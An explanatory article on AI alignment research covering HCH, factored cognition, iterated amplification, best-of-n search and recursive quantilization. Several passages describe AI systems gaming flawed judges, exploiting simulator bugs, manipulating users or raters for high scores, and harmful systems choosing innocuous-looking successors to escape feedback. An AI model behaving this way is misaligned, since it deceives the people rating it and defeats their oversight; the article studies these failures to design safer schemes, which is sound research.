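# HCH and factored cognition: answering hard questions without searching for the best answer

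## What does it mean to answer a question by search?

HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealised way of answering hard questions. A person takes a question, splits it into parts and hands each part to a copy of the same arrangement, where a copy of the person may split it again. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed HCH as part of work on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that do what people intend. HCH rests on the hypothesis, called factored cognition, that people can do most hard thinking as many small, mostly independent tasks.

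HCH can answer a question without generating a thousand candidate answers and keeping the one that scores highest. Recursive quantilization, a related proposal by the researcher Abram Demski, does improve a system by searching over candidates, but it picks at random among the good ones instead of taking the best. Whether avoiding search matters for safety, and how much it reduces ability, depends on how search affects the answer.

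### Following a procedure and picking a winner

Someone stuck on a crossword clue can search for the answer by trying words until one fits the squares. They need only candidate words and a way to test them, and don't have to know how to get from the clue to the answer. A clerk adding up a column of figures instead follows a procedure that leads step by step to a single total, and anyone who doubts the total can go back over the steps.

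Alex Flint's *Search versus design* applies this contrast to engineering. In design, people build a thing up from materials they understand. In search, they write down an objective function (a rule that gives every candidate a score), evaluate many candidates and take the one that scores highest. Flint's example is a program for sorting lists of whole numbers, in a setting where one wrong output would kill many people. A programmer could write the algorithm piece by piece and know why it works, or train a neural network and test it on as many lists as time allows, which still leaves infinitely many untested. Flint would not trust the network without examining how it works inside. The main argument for search is that it can produce programs nobody knew how to write by hand, such as one that tells pictures of cats from pictures of dogs.

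Demski drew a related distinction in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process tries out explicit candidates, gets feedback on each, and outputs one of them at the end. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, has only one path through the world, so each step matters. The distinction blurs because a controller can use selection internally. A chess program is a controller because it plays a single game, yet it chooses each move by examining many possible moves. Demski thinks that including a search is the best way anyone knows to build a very powerful controller. Answering a question by search is selection, because it generates many candidate answers, scores them, and returns one with a high score.

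### What a sound judge buys

The simplest form of search is best-of-n sampling, which AI developers use widely. As Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, a language model generates n independent answers to the same question, a judge scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The judge may be a suite of software tests, a second language model, or a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which answers people would prefer.

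Search is attractive partly because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. The research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The paper allows for exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions where the user doesn't also want an explanation to evaluate.

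Suppose the judge is sound, so that a correct answer always scores above a wrong one. Then best-of-n fails only if none of the n candidates is correct. Let p be the chance that a single answer is correct. One answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, all n are wrong with probability (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, a single sample succeeds 1% of the time, 100 samples include at least one success 63% of the time, and 1,000 samples almost always do. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found similar gains in *Large Language Monkeys*, where they had a language model attempt the software repairs in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts at each, counting a problem as solved if at least one attempt worked. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

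The formula overstates search's chance of success if p is an average across questions, because questions differ in difficulty. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average problem in a set of 128 mathematics questions 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would raise the chance of success to 96%. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems, and extra samples help very little when p is close to zero.

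### What a flawed judge costs

Suppose that one candidate answer in 1,000 is wrong but fools the judge into scoring it above everything else. It might be a fluent proof with an error buried in the middle. Someone who takes a single sample gets such an answer 0.1% of the time, but someone who takes the best of n gets one whenever the n samples include at least one. The same formula therefore applies, with p = 0.001. For 100 samples the chance is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, and for 1,000 samples it is 63%. The model and the judge are the same in each case, so the increase comes entirely from selecting among more samples.

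Search can still help when the judge is flawed. Suppose also that one answer in 100 is excellent and the rest are mediocre. With the flawed judge, the search returns an excellent answer only if the batch contains an excellent one and no misleading one, which has probability 0.999^n − 0.989^n.

| Samples | Misleading answer returned (flawed judge) | Excellent answer returned (flawed judge) | Excellent answer returned (sound judge) |
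|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 57% | 63% |
| 240 | 21% | 72% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% | over 99.9% |

With the flawed judge, excellent answers become more likely up to about 240 samples. Beyond that they become rarer, and with enough samples they disappear. The share of misleading answers rises throughout, even while search appears to be working.

Huang and colleagues proved a theoretical counterpart to the made-up numbers, a bound on how far best-of-n can fall short of a good comparison policy. The bound has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The other grows in proportion to the square root of n times the judge's typical error on ordinary samples. They also constructed cases in which the loss does grow this way. This can happen because a judge that is accurate on typical answers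 may be poor on strange ones, and a larger batch is more likely to contain strange ones.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value. They show that, for best-of-n and some similar methods, true quality either moves in one direction as the search gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. Quality can therefore rise and then fall, improve steadily, or decline from the start.

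Whether success collapses or levels off as n grows depends on which answers get the judge's top score. Iyengar proves that the success rate of picking the highest scorer approaches the share of correct answers among those with the top score. In the example above, that share is zero. If the judge only passes or fails each answer and the system returns a random pass, success levels off. Suppose a model is right one time in ten, and the judge passes every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 correct and 45 wrong ones pass, so success can't exceed about 69%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) stress in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that more computing can't raise this ceiling, because drawing more samples doesn't change how often the judge passes wrong answers.

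Sriraman and Block (2026) defend best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measure success by win-rate, the share of comparisons in which the returned answer beats a reference answer. By that measure, and under fairly mild conditions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n does as well as any method based on sampling and scoring. They agree that it goes wrong when n is too large, and they propose a variant that guards against this. Success therefore depends heavily on knowing when to stop sampling, which Huang and colleagues warn may be impossible for any particular question.

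The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed the core idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy. It is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of user satisfaction. Users' reported satisfaction may be a decent guide to whether a system benefits society in the long run, but a system that maximises those reports may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

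### Where the optimisation happens

The selection described so far happens explicitly, between a question and its answer. Optimisation, in the broad sense of pressure towards a high score, can also occur while developers train a model and in the thinking of a person whom the model copies. A system may have a lot of optimisation in one of these places and none in another.

A neural network computes its output from a very large set of adjustable numbers. The training program repeatedly runs the network, scores the output, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that improves the score (a gradient step). In imitation learning, the score measures how well the network predicts an answer that somebody has already given. In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own answers, and training rewards each one and makes the well-rewarded ones more common.

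Reinforcement learning is not limited to what a demonstrator would do. Leike and colleagues give a good and a bad example of what it can find. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, played a move (Move 37) that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour, while other programs have earned high rewards by exploiting a bug in their simulator. Reinforcement learning is also more like best-of-n than it may seem. As Sriraman and Block point out, the current way of training models to reason at length depends on sampling many answers in parallel to estimate the reward. If one of those answers fools the judge, the next gradient step makes similar answers more likely. Imitation learning is also a search, because it uses gradient steps to find a network that predicts well. But it doesn't favour a wrong answer for being impressive, unless the demonstrator made the same kind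 of mistake.

After training, a model's weights are fixed, and whether it answers by search depends on how people use it. A network trained purely by imitation becomes part of a search if someone samples 1,000 answers from it and keeps the one that scores highest, while a network trained by reinforcement can answer once, with no comparison between answers.

The person in HCH may also search. Someone choosing a chess move imagines several and compares them, and a network that imitates this person well enough may end up doing the same. The person might even write an instruction to list a hundred plans and rank them. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, treats optimisation by people as the acceptable kind. Hubinger describes the hope that all of HCH's optimisation power comes from the humans in it, whose conduct the designers can control.

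### Amplification and distillation

Christiano and colleagues designed iterated amplification to train models on tasks that no person can perform or judge as a whole. A human expert H breaks a question into sub-questions, several copies of the current model X answer them, and H puts together a final answer. This step is called amplification, and the combined system, written Amplify^H(X), should do better than X alone. In the next step, distillation, X learns to give the slow combined system's answers directly. The improved X then assists H, and the cycle repeats. HCH is what the cycle would approach if it ran forever with perfect learning.

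OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person could split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Splitting these tasks further eventually produces ones small enough for a person to do unaided, such as deciding whether one line in a log file is suspicious.

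AlphaGo Zero, a later Go program, learned through much the same cycle, but its amplification step was a search. The program explored many lines of play and learned to predict the moves that came out best, with winning the game as a fixed external objective. Iterated amplification has no external objective, and what counts as a good answer is implicit in how the person divides questions and combines the results. The scheme still allows search. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments, but they suspected that many important applications would instead derive a reward from the amplified system and train X to maximise it.

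### Two ways for training to go wrong

Alignment researchers separate two questions about any training scheme. Hubinger describes outer alignment as the question of whether we would like a model that was trying to optimise the objective we train it on. Inner alignment is the question of whether training produces such a model. The flawed judge is a failure of outer alignment, because a system that maximised the judge's score would return only misleading answers. Inner alignment could fail even with a flawless judge, if the network learned to pursue another goal that happened to earn good scores during training.

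The distinction comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which is largely about trained networks that run a search of their own. It also briefly argues for doing without search, because a learned algorithm that is not an optimizer might not push its objective so far that outcomes stop being good. This is not guaranteed. Demski points out in *Selection vs Control* that a system can steer powerfully towards a result without comparing any candidates, as a plant does, and that the result could be very bad. Such a system would not, however, explicitly plan a betrayal.

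Search over answers raised the misleading answer from 0.1% to 63%, but under a sound judge it raised the excellent answer from 1% to near certainty. Giving up search would remove both effects. Can a system become strong without this kind of selection, and if so, would it be safer?

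## How does HCH answer a question?

HCH is meant to gain strength from the amount of thinking people do. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in January 2016, Christiano (2018) imagined a person called Hugh who can ask a machine questions. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit.

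The definition fits into a few lines of pseudocode:

```
HCH(question):
    show the question to a fresh copy of the person
    while the copy wants help:
        the copy writes a sub-question
        stop the copy's clock
        reply = HCH(sub-question)
        restart the clock and show the copy the reply
    return the copy's answer
```

A fresh copy has no memory of any other question. Copies can ask their sub-questions one at a time, so the second can depend on the reply to the first. The definition does not specify who the person is or how long each copy may think. Rafael Harth, commenting on the post, therefore treats HCH as a family of schemes, one for each choice of person and thinking time.

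### A conjecture and its lemmas

In an example by the commenter Vaniver, someone asks HCH whether a mathematical conjecture is true. The first copy of Hugh can't prove it, but sees how to prove it given three smaller results, lemmas A, B and C, so he sends off each one as a separate question.

The copy who receives A can't prove it either, but could do so with lemmas Aa, Ab and Ac, and asks about those. The copy who receives Aa sees a proof and returns it. Suppose Ab also comes back with a proof, but Ac with a counterexample. The copy working on A now knows that this proof won't work, and can look for a lemma to replace Ac or report that A remains unsettled. If proofs of A, B and C all eventually reach the first copy, that copy combines them into a proof of the conjecture.

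Messages travel only up and down the tree, so two copies in distant branches may need the same lemma without knowing of each other. Vaniver notes that the tree could prove one lemma thousands of times. Nobody in the example wrote many proofs and kept the best-looking one, although the copy working on A tried a second route when the first failed.

### When the recursion ends

In a comment on the post, Richard Kennaway asked how this could ever stop. If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, then a perfect copy of Hugh facing the same question will also ask the machine, and so will the copy's copy. Vaniver agreed that passing a question on unchanged creates an endless chain of copies, none of which does any work. The recursion ends if Hugh answers the questions that are easy enough and splits the rest into smaller ones, as long as "smaller" is defined so that questions can't keep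 getting smaller forever.

Kennaway then objected that such a machine would only give the answer Hugh would have reached on his own, but faster. That may be true of a Hugh with unlimited time and a perfect memory. But each copy has perhaps an hour, and together the copies in the tree can work for far more hours than Hugh will ever have. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes HCH as an attempt to capture what a person would think about a topic after considering it for arbitrarily long.

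If the questions go round in circles, the definition may no longer pick out a single HCH. An earlier post of Christiano's, *Implementing our considered judgment*, sets out the mathematics. Let J be a function that returns an answer to any question, and let R[J] be the function that returns what the person would answer after consulting J. Since the person can use J as much as they like, R[J] should be at least as good as J. HCH is a function for which

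J = R[J]

Mathematicians call such a J a fixed point of R. Someone who consults J about a question and then thinks it over reaches the same answer J gave.

If every chain of sub-questions ends, there is exactly one fixed point. The person answers the questions at the bottom without consulting J, so those answers are the same whatever J is. They determine the answers one level up, which determine the answers at the next level, and so on to the top.

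Suppose Hugh responds to a yes-or-no question by asking the machine the same question and repeating its reply. A machine that replies "yes" satisfies the definition, and so does one that replies "no". If Hugh instead gives the opposite of the machine's reply, neither works, and the only fixed point is a machine that replies "yes" at random half the time. If J may answer at random, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be many.

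Circles can also arise by accident. A person could work out whether White wins from a chess position by asking the same question about the position after each legal move, and so on down to checkmate. But positions can recur, and someone who overlooks this may make the answer for a position depend on itself. A wrong answer can then be as consistent as the right one.

Some fixed points could be harmful. The commenter cousin_it suggested a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. If every copy consults the machine and reads this text, every copy returns it, and the equation holds. Christiano had described the same possibility in the earlier post as a virus, V. He thought such an extreme outcome unlikely because people can answer some questions directly and would have no reason to answer those with V. He also wasn't sure that any text has such power. In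 reply to cousin_it, he agreed that HCH has a class of solutions when the questions are circular, and said he wouldn't count on a method finding a good one by magic.

The earlier post mentions a fallback of focusing on questions whose chains of sub-questions always end. Copies could help ensure this by passing down a list of the questions above them, as Vaniver suggested, so that a copy who finds their own question on the list knows they are in a loop. A harmful answer can then enter the tree only if some copy writes it, rather than merely by sustaining itself through a loop.

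### From a single call to a tree

Ought, a non-profit that has studied how to break thinking into small tasks, starts from a finite number of workers in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, because nobody can hire an unlimited number. In its notation, H is a worker with 15 minutes, x is a task, and f(x, n) is the result of using at most n calls to workers.

With a single call, f(x, n) = H(x), and the system can solve only what one worker can solve in 15 minutes. Iteration adds a relay of workers. For three calls,

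f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

where each worker sees the task, the number of calls left and the previous worker's partial answer. This already allows a very long train of thought, provided that each worker can read the notes and add to them within the time limit. Recursion lets workers call other workers, who can make calls of their own, up to the overall limit of n. To find 351 × 5019, a worker could ask others for 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019 and add 5019 to the total. HCH is the case of recursion in which n has no limit.

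In recursion with real workers, each worker gets a budget of calls and decides how much of it each sub-question may use. If a worker's clock stops while they wait for the answer to a sub-question, they can keep thinking about the task without using up their time. Ought prefers to solve this by giving the task to a new worker after each reply, along with any notes the last worker left.

A worker also can't do much with a task that takes more than 15 minutes to read, such as sorting a list of a million items. Ought addresses this with pointers, which are labels that stand for pieces of data. Workers can open a pointer to see what it contains or pass it on unopened, so a worker can direct operations on a book without reading it. With pointers, the tree can in principle run any computer program, since each worker could carry out one step of a simple computer. In a talk on the project, Ought (2018)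 concluded that if such a system can't solve a problem, it is because the system can't come up with the right program by combining short tasks, not because it couldn't run that program.

People now call the 2016 definition weak HCH, because copies can only ask, answer and split questions. In strong HCH, they can also hold conversations. In Ought's description, a copy can send follow-up messages to a particular copy and give others a pointer to that copy. Zhu's description also includes a shared memory that all the copies can read and write. The terms cause confusion because, as Zhu points out, most people use "HCH" for the weak version, while Christiano came to use it for the strong one.

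The difference between weak and strong HCH matters most for tasks that require accumulated knowledge. Zhu considers how the HCH of a person who doesn't know calculus could work out how to build a rocket. Zhu expects weak HCH to struggle, but thinks strong HCH could manage if knowledge built up in the shared memory while the people worked on it like ants in a colony. Zhu is unsure how this would work in detail.

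Ought also lists additions that might make a tree more reliable. In plain recursion, a mistake by the worker at the top makes the final answer wrong, and a mistake lower down can spread if nobody catches it. Persistence lets later workers revise any part of the tree and marks the parts that depend on the change as out of date. Reflection lets a worker examine a record of the whole tree. Meta-execution replaces each worker's decision with a second tree, whose workers decide what to do while looking at the original question only in small pieces.

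### How large is the tree?

To make HCH easier to picture, cousin_it asked what it could do with 10 levels, 10 questions per person and one day of thinking each. One person at the top consults 10 people, who consult 100, and so on down to a billion people at the tenth level. The total is

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000,000 = 1,111,111,111 person-days

or about 3 million years of thought. People on the bottom level, who have nobody to consult, do nine-tenths of it. Everything they discover has to reach the person at the top through ten answers, which that person must absorb within a day.

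Christiano guessed that such a tree could roughly go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if its members could use pointers. He said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it did not see how to share his optimism, since one day isn't enough for anyone to become fluent in calculus, and asked what the people at each level would do all day, but got no reply in the thread.

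Adding people doesn't answer this objection, because each new person also has only a day. Zhu's case for optimism relies instead on very long reflection. Suppose a person with an IQ of 180 could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, starting from arithmetic alone. Suppose also that each 20-point drop in IQ, down to 120, makes progress 100 times slower. Then someone with an IQ of 120 could prove the theorem in 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or 2 billion years.

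If each person thinks for a day and asks ten questions, a tree with 13 levels supplies about 3 billion years of thinking, more than Zhu's figure. But the exchange rates are assumptions, and they might be wrong if there are ideas a person could never reach, however long they thought. Zhu's figure is also for one person who remembers and builds on earlier work, whereas the tree supplies about a trillion separate days. The comparison holds only if many short pieces of thinking can replace a long one.

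### The factored cognition hypothesis

The factored cognition hypothesis holds that people who each work briefly and separately on part of a task can usually match one person working on the whole task over time. In its 2018 talk, Ought asked whether this holds for essentially all important tasks, and whether, with a large enough budget, this approach can solve problems better than any other systematic approach.

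A yes to the first question wouldn't guarantee a yes to the second, because a tree might match a good mathematician and then stop improving no matter how many people joined it. HCH can keep up with very powerful AI systems only if the second answer is yes. Ought later clarified that factored cognition is a research question about thinking and not, by itself, a way to build safe AI, because developers would still need a way to train a system on the results.

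Many tasks that look indivisible can be divided, which is one reason for optimism. Zhu splits work on a hard mathematical problem into thinking of possible approaches and trying each one. Thinking of approaches can begin with noting features of the problem and asking whether a similar one has a known solution. Ought emphasizes questions about method. A worker can first ask "What approach should we take to this problem?" and then ask someone else to carry out the suggested approach. The first question can have its own large tree, so the method needn't be one that the worker at the top would have thought of.

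Ought gives an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook as an example of a hard case. A student who reaches it has solved many easier exercises and acquired concepts and habits that they often can't put into words. A worker with 15 minutes has none of this, so the tree has to replace it with explicit notes, and Ought wasn't sure how to do that. cousin_it raised the same objection to the calculus guess. The hypothesis therefore depends on how much of what people learn over months they can write down for a stranger to use within minutes.

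The result may also depend on who is in the tree. *Implementing our considered judgment* gives the example of a four-year-old with a question about political economy. Consulting copies of the same child would probably produce nothing better than the child's first reaction. Christiano thought that adults might be different in kind, because they know to ask how they should approach a question and have time to use the answer. An adult who could consult copies of themselves could probably play perfect chess by working through every line, but the child would still play terribly. If adults are not different in kind, the child's failure suggests that adults would also fail on harder questions.

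### Versions that someone could build

There are three common ways to read HCH. The first is as an ideal of judgement, and Christiano proposed it as the best precise definition available of "a human's enlightened judgment." The second is as an alignment scheme, or at least the target of one, so developers ask how closely a real system can approach it and what that would require. The third is as a model of computation in which the person is the basic operation, so computer scientists can ask which problems a tree of such operations can solve. HCH can succeed on one reading and fail on another, since a tree might solve very hard problems and still be a poor guide to what the person would want on reflection.

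HCH cannot be built under any of the three readings, so Christiano defined versions based on things that developers might have. The first, written HCHᴾ, uses a prediction algorithm P. It is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Predicting HCH, by contrast, would require P to forecast the result of an endless tree that nobody can observe. For HCHᴾ, developers can let a real person consult the current version, record the answer and train P on it. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to predict less well but to be easier to implement. Harth notes that reaching HCHᴾ exactly by training in rounds would take infinitely many rounds.

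The market's version replaces P with traders, who bet on what a person will say after consulting the market's own predictions.

The maximising version of HCH, max-HCHᴬ, uses a reinforcement learning algorithm A to search for the output that a person would rate most highly. The person consults max-HCHᴬ before giving the rating. The original definition does not include this search. An answer can get the highest rating by misleading the person, whose advice comes from a system that is also optimised for high ratings.

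An earlier version of *Humans Consulting HCH* contrasts this with having A maximise the score HCH itself would give. Christiano thought the latter much more likely to lead to good actions. But nobody can run HCH to get its scores, so ordinary training methods would have no feedback to learn from.

None of these versions can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ, the version with explicit search, could probably be as capable as its learner, while the versions built on a predictor or a market probably couldn't match theirs. He also saw a conflict between ability and safety in the choice of person, since a more guarded person makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that person's interests.

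### Training towards HCH

Iterated amplification approaches HCH by training a model on one level of the tree at a time. Besides the expert H and the learner X, the version that Christiano and colleagues tested has a second model, H′, which learns to imitate H. Four processes run at once:

1. Take a question from the training set. H asks a sub-question and X answers it, a fixed number of times, and then H gives a final answer. Save the transcript.
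2. Train H′ on the transcripts to predict H's sub-questions and final answers.
3. Take more questions and let H′ answer them with X's help. Save each question with its answer.
4. Train X to give those answers directly.

H′ saves the expert's time. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine replies. In the paper's toy tasks, this took tens of thousands of examples, while learning the full answers took tens of millions. H′ needs continual retraining because X's replies change as X improves.

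One of the toy tasks shows how X learns to answer harder questions. X gets a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after k shuffles, for k from 2 to 63. A hand-written program takes the place of H and can look up where one shuffle sends an item. For more shuffles, it splits the problem in half. If k is 20, it asks X where the item is after 10 shuffles, then where an item in that position would be after 10 more. If k is odd, it also looks up one extra shuffle.

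X begins by answering at random, but H can handle two or three shuffles through look-ups alone, and X learns to copy those answers. Once X is reliable up to three shuffles, H and X together can manage four to seven. Once X has learned these, the pair can manage 8 to 15, then 16 to 31, then 32 to 63. Each stage roughly doubles the number of shuffles the pair can handle, although H only ever splits a problem in half. The pair makes slightly more mistakes at each new stage than X made at the one before, because a correct answer now depends on several correct replies.

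X must therefore be good at the sub-questions as well as the questions that people care about. Christiano had described this problem in *Implementing our considered judgment*. A predictor trained on random questions could get 99.999% of them right and still be useless, because nearly all possible questions are gibberish. He proposed having the predictor generate practice questions like the ones that come up when answering other questions. In the 2018 scheme, the designer has to choose a set of training questions broad enough to include the sub-questions.

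If all goes well, X eventually gives roughly the answers that an exponentially large team of copies of H would give, but X contains no such team. The tree is used only to produce training data, and X may find its answers in a way unrelated to how H split the questions. Christiano and colleagues consider this flexibility important because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. HCH therefore describes at most what X answers. Zhu stresses that no system produced in the process thinks like HCH, and that the closest resemblance comes during amplification, when several copies of the model divide up a task.

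## How does recursive quantilization use search instead?

In HCH, a person decides how to split each question and how to interpret the answers. Recursive quantilization leaves more of that work to search. People supply a way to generate candidate systems and a way to score them, a search picks one system, and that system helps set up the next search. Always picking the top scorer is dangerous when the scoring is flawed, so Demski's scheme uses a milder search called quantilization.

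### Picking at random from the top

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer needs a base distribution (a trusted way of generating options at random), a scoring rule, and a fraction q. It ranks the options by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. To approximate this with q = 1%, someone could generate 1,000 answers from the base distribution, keep the ten with the highest scores, and pick one of them at random.

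MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces Taylor's work, suggests a base distribution that weights each action by how likely a person is to perform it. Suppose an AI system is scored on how far cancer rates fall. A plan that made people die of some other illness first could score very well, and a maximiser would adopt it if nothing scored higher. A quantilizer probably wouldn't, because people almost never propose such plans.

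The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove, and Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the main step. Write D(a) for the probability that the base distribution produces option a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer does. The top slice has a total probability of q under the base distribution. The quantilizer has to spread a total probability of 1 over the same slice, so it multiplies each option's probability by 1/q. Options below the slice get zero, and an option that straddles the edge gets at most D(a)/q. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If c is the probability that the base distribution produces a catastrophic option, adding up over all the catastrophic options gives

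P(catastrophe) = ΣQ(a) ≤ ΣD(a)/q = c/q

If c is one in a million and q is 1%, the risk is at most one in 10,000. The risk is that high only if every catastrophic option ranks in the top 1%. The bound doesn't depend on the scoring rule, so it holds even for a rule designed to favour catastrophes.

In the earlier example of the flawed judge, one answer in 1,000 is misleading and outscores everything else, one in 100 is excellent, and the rest are mediocre. An exact quantilizer would behave as follows.

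| Fraction q | Misleading | Excellent | Mediocre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (one ordinary sample) | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| 1% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At q = 1%, the quantilizer returns a misleading answer about as often as taking the best of 100 samples does, but it returns an excellent answer 90% of the time, compared with 57% for the best of 100. At q = 0.1%, it returns only misleading answers, which the bound allows because c/q is then 1. So whoever sets q needs a rough estimate of c.

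Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in a particular sense. Suppose we know how much harm the base distribution does on average, but not which options are harmful. To guarantee that the expected harm is at most 10 times that average, a system must make no option more than 10 times as likely as the base distribution does. Among systems that obey this limit, a quantilizer with q = 10% has the highest expected score.

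The limit applies to good options too. If the base distribution produces a brilliant answer once in a billion draws, a 1% quantilizer produces it at most once in 10 million. A quantilizer whose base distribution imitated human players would be unlikely to find AlphaGo's Move 37. So one round of quantilization can improve only modestly on the base distribution, which is a reason to use many rounds.

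### Where the guarantee runs out

Carey showed that quantilization gives the best guarantee on average performance when the effects the designers left out of the score can only make outcomes worse than the score suggests, or at most a limited amount better. If the omitted effects could be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee. The base distribution might have a harmless average only because rare benefits balance rare disasters, and a quantilizer could discard the benefits and keep the disasters.

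Ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, according to MIRI. Suppose a harmful plan has three steps and the base distribution picks each one 1% of the time, so the whole plan has a base probability of one in a million. If each step is the top-scoring 1% of actions at that point, a 1% quantilizer that chooses one step at a time will carry out the whole plan.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with imperfect scores. A car had to reach a finish line but scored points for being far to the right, so it could score well by staying on the right-hand hill without finishing. A hopping robot had to move forwards without falling, but it was scored on how far it leaned forwards. In a pinball game, a player could score many points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the highest-scoring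 human demonstrations.

The quantilizers did better on all three tasks than a reinforcement learner that maximised the score, which exploited the flaw in the score each time. But they clearly beat ordinary imitation only on the robot task at q = 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the one task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that a trained quantilizer only approximates the exact one and has access only to samples from the base distribution. The experiments support the claim that quantilization is safer than maximising a bad score, but give much weaker support to the claim that it outperforms imitation.

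### Searching for a better question-answerer

Demski was interested in quantilizers because he expected every scoring rule to be flawed. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), he considers how people might tell a machine what they value. If they write their values down, they will leave things out. They could have the machine learn their values instead, but then they need a rule for how it should learn, and a bad rule can lead the machine to manipulate them. They could have it learn that rule too, but this requires another rule. Each step seems to help but leaves the same problem one level up. Demski wanted a system that could learn at all the levels, and offered recursive quantilization to show that the idea wasn't simply impossible.

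*Recursive Quantilizers II* (Demski, 2020) gives the fuller version of the scheme, which searches over question-answering systems. Each system might be a program or a neural network. People can ask it ordinary questions, and they can also ask it for a scoring rule to judge other question-answering systems and for a base distribution of systems that would be safe to sample from.

People have to supply the first scoring rule and the first base distribution themselves. Quantilizing with this starting pair produces systems that can supply the next pair. In pseudocode, with "level" for the height of the tree, the ideal is:

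```
SYSTEM(level):
    if level is 1:
        score, base = the pair that people supplied
    otherwise:
        A = SYSTEM(level - 1)
        B = SYSTEM(level - 1)
        score = A's answer to "How should we score systems?"
        base  = B's answer to "Which systems are safe to draw from?"
    return a random pick from the top fraction q of base, ranked by score
```

A and B come from separate branches, so no system evaluates itself, and a system from one branch might detect a mistake in another. Demski leaves open how to choose q. It could stay fixed, or a third system could propose it.

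A tree with ten levels takes 2^10 − 1, or 1,023, quantilizations, and each has to score many systems. The practical version therefore alternates quantilization with distillation, much as iterated amplification alternates amplification with distillation. Developers first quantilize with the human pair, then train a fast model to generate systems like the resulting ones. They draw two systems from this model, ask one for a scoring rule and the other for a base distribution, quantilize again, and train the next model on the results. Each model generates whole question-answering systems, whereas the model X in iterated amplification generates answers.

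With perfect distillation, the process would approach a fixed point, where another round changes nothing. HCH is also a fixed point, and in both cases there are many fixed points, some of them useless or harmful. Demski relies on the starting pair to lead the process to a good one.

### Feedback on how a system reaches its answers

Demski set out nine criteria for learning what people want. Several follow from the idea that any piece of feedback may be wrong. People should be able to express uncertainty when they give feedback, and the system should be able to reinterpret that feedback later, for instance if somebody's ratings turn out to get worse just before lunch.

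Process-level feedback, meaning feedback on how a system reaches its answers, is the criterion that most separates the scheme from a search over answers. A system that manipulates its raters will get good ratings, so ratings alone can't remove the manipulation, but people who can inspect the system's reasoning can reject it.

The starting score in *Recursive Quantilizers II* uses a large collection of questions that people have answered, which gives the systems their general knowledge. It also uses systems whose code people have labelled as acceptable or bad, and records of systems at work in which people have marked the bad steps. A system scores well partly by judging other systems as the people did, so when it later supplies a scoring rule, that rule should mark down a candidate with good answers but suspicious-looking code.

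Demski wants this feedback to reach every part of the system that learns, because a separate supervising part that nobody could correct would have its own inner alignment problem. His first version, in *Learning Normativity*, didn't achieve this. Harmful systems in the initial distribution could choose successors that looked harmless but had subtle faults, and then disappear from later rounds. Someone who gave feedback on the final systems would find no trace of the harmful ones. The revised scheme applies the human scoring rule to systems from the first quantilization onwards.

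People also can't find every harmful pattern of reasoning, so the system has to generalise from the examples they do find. Demski hopes that as the system learns to judge other systems, it will apply what it learns at one level to the others. The same system has to answer ordinary questions, questions about scoring, and questions about how to score scoring rules, and a compact system has to reuse much of the same machinery for all three.

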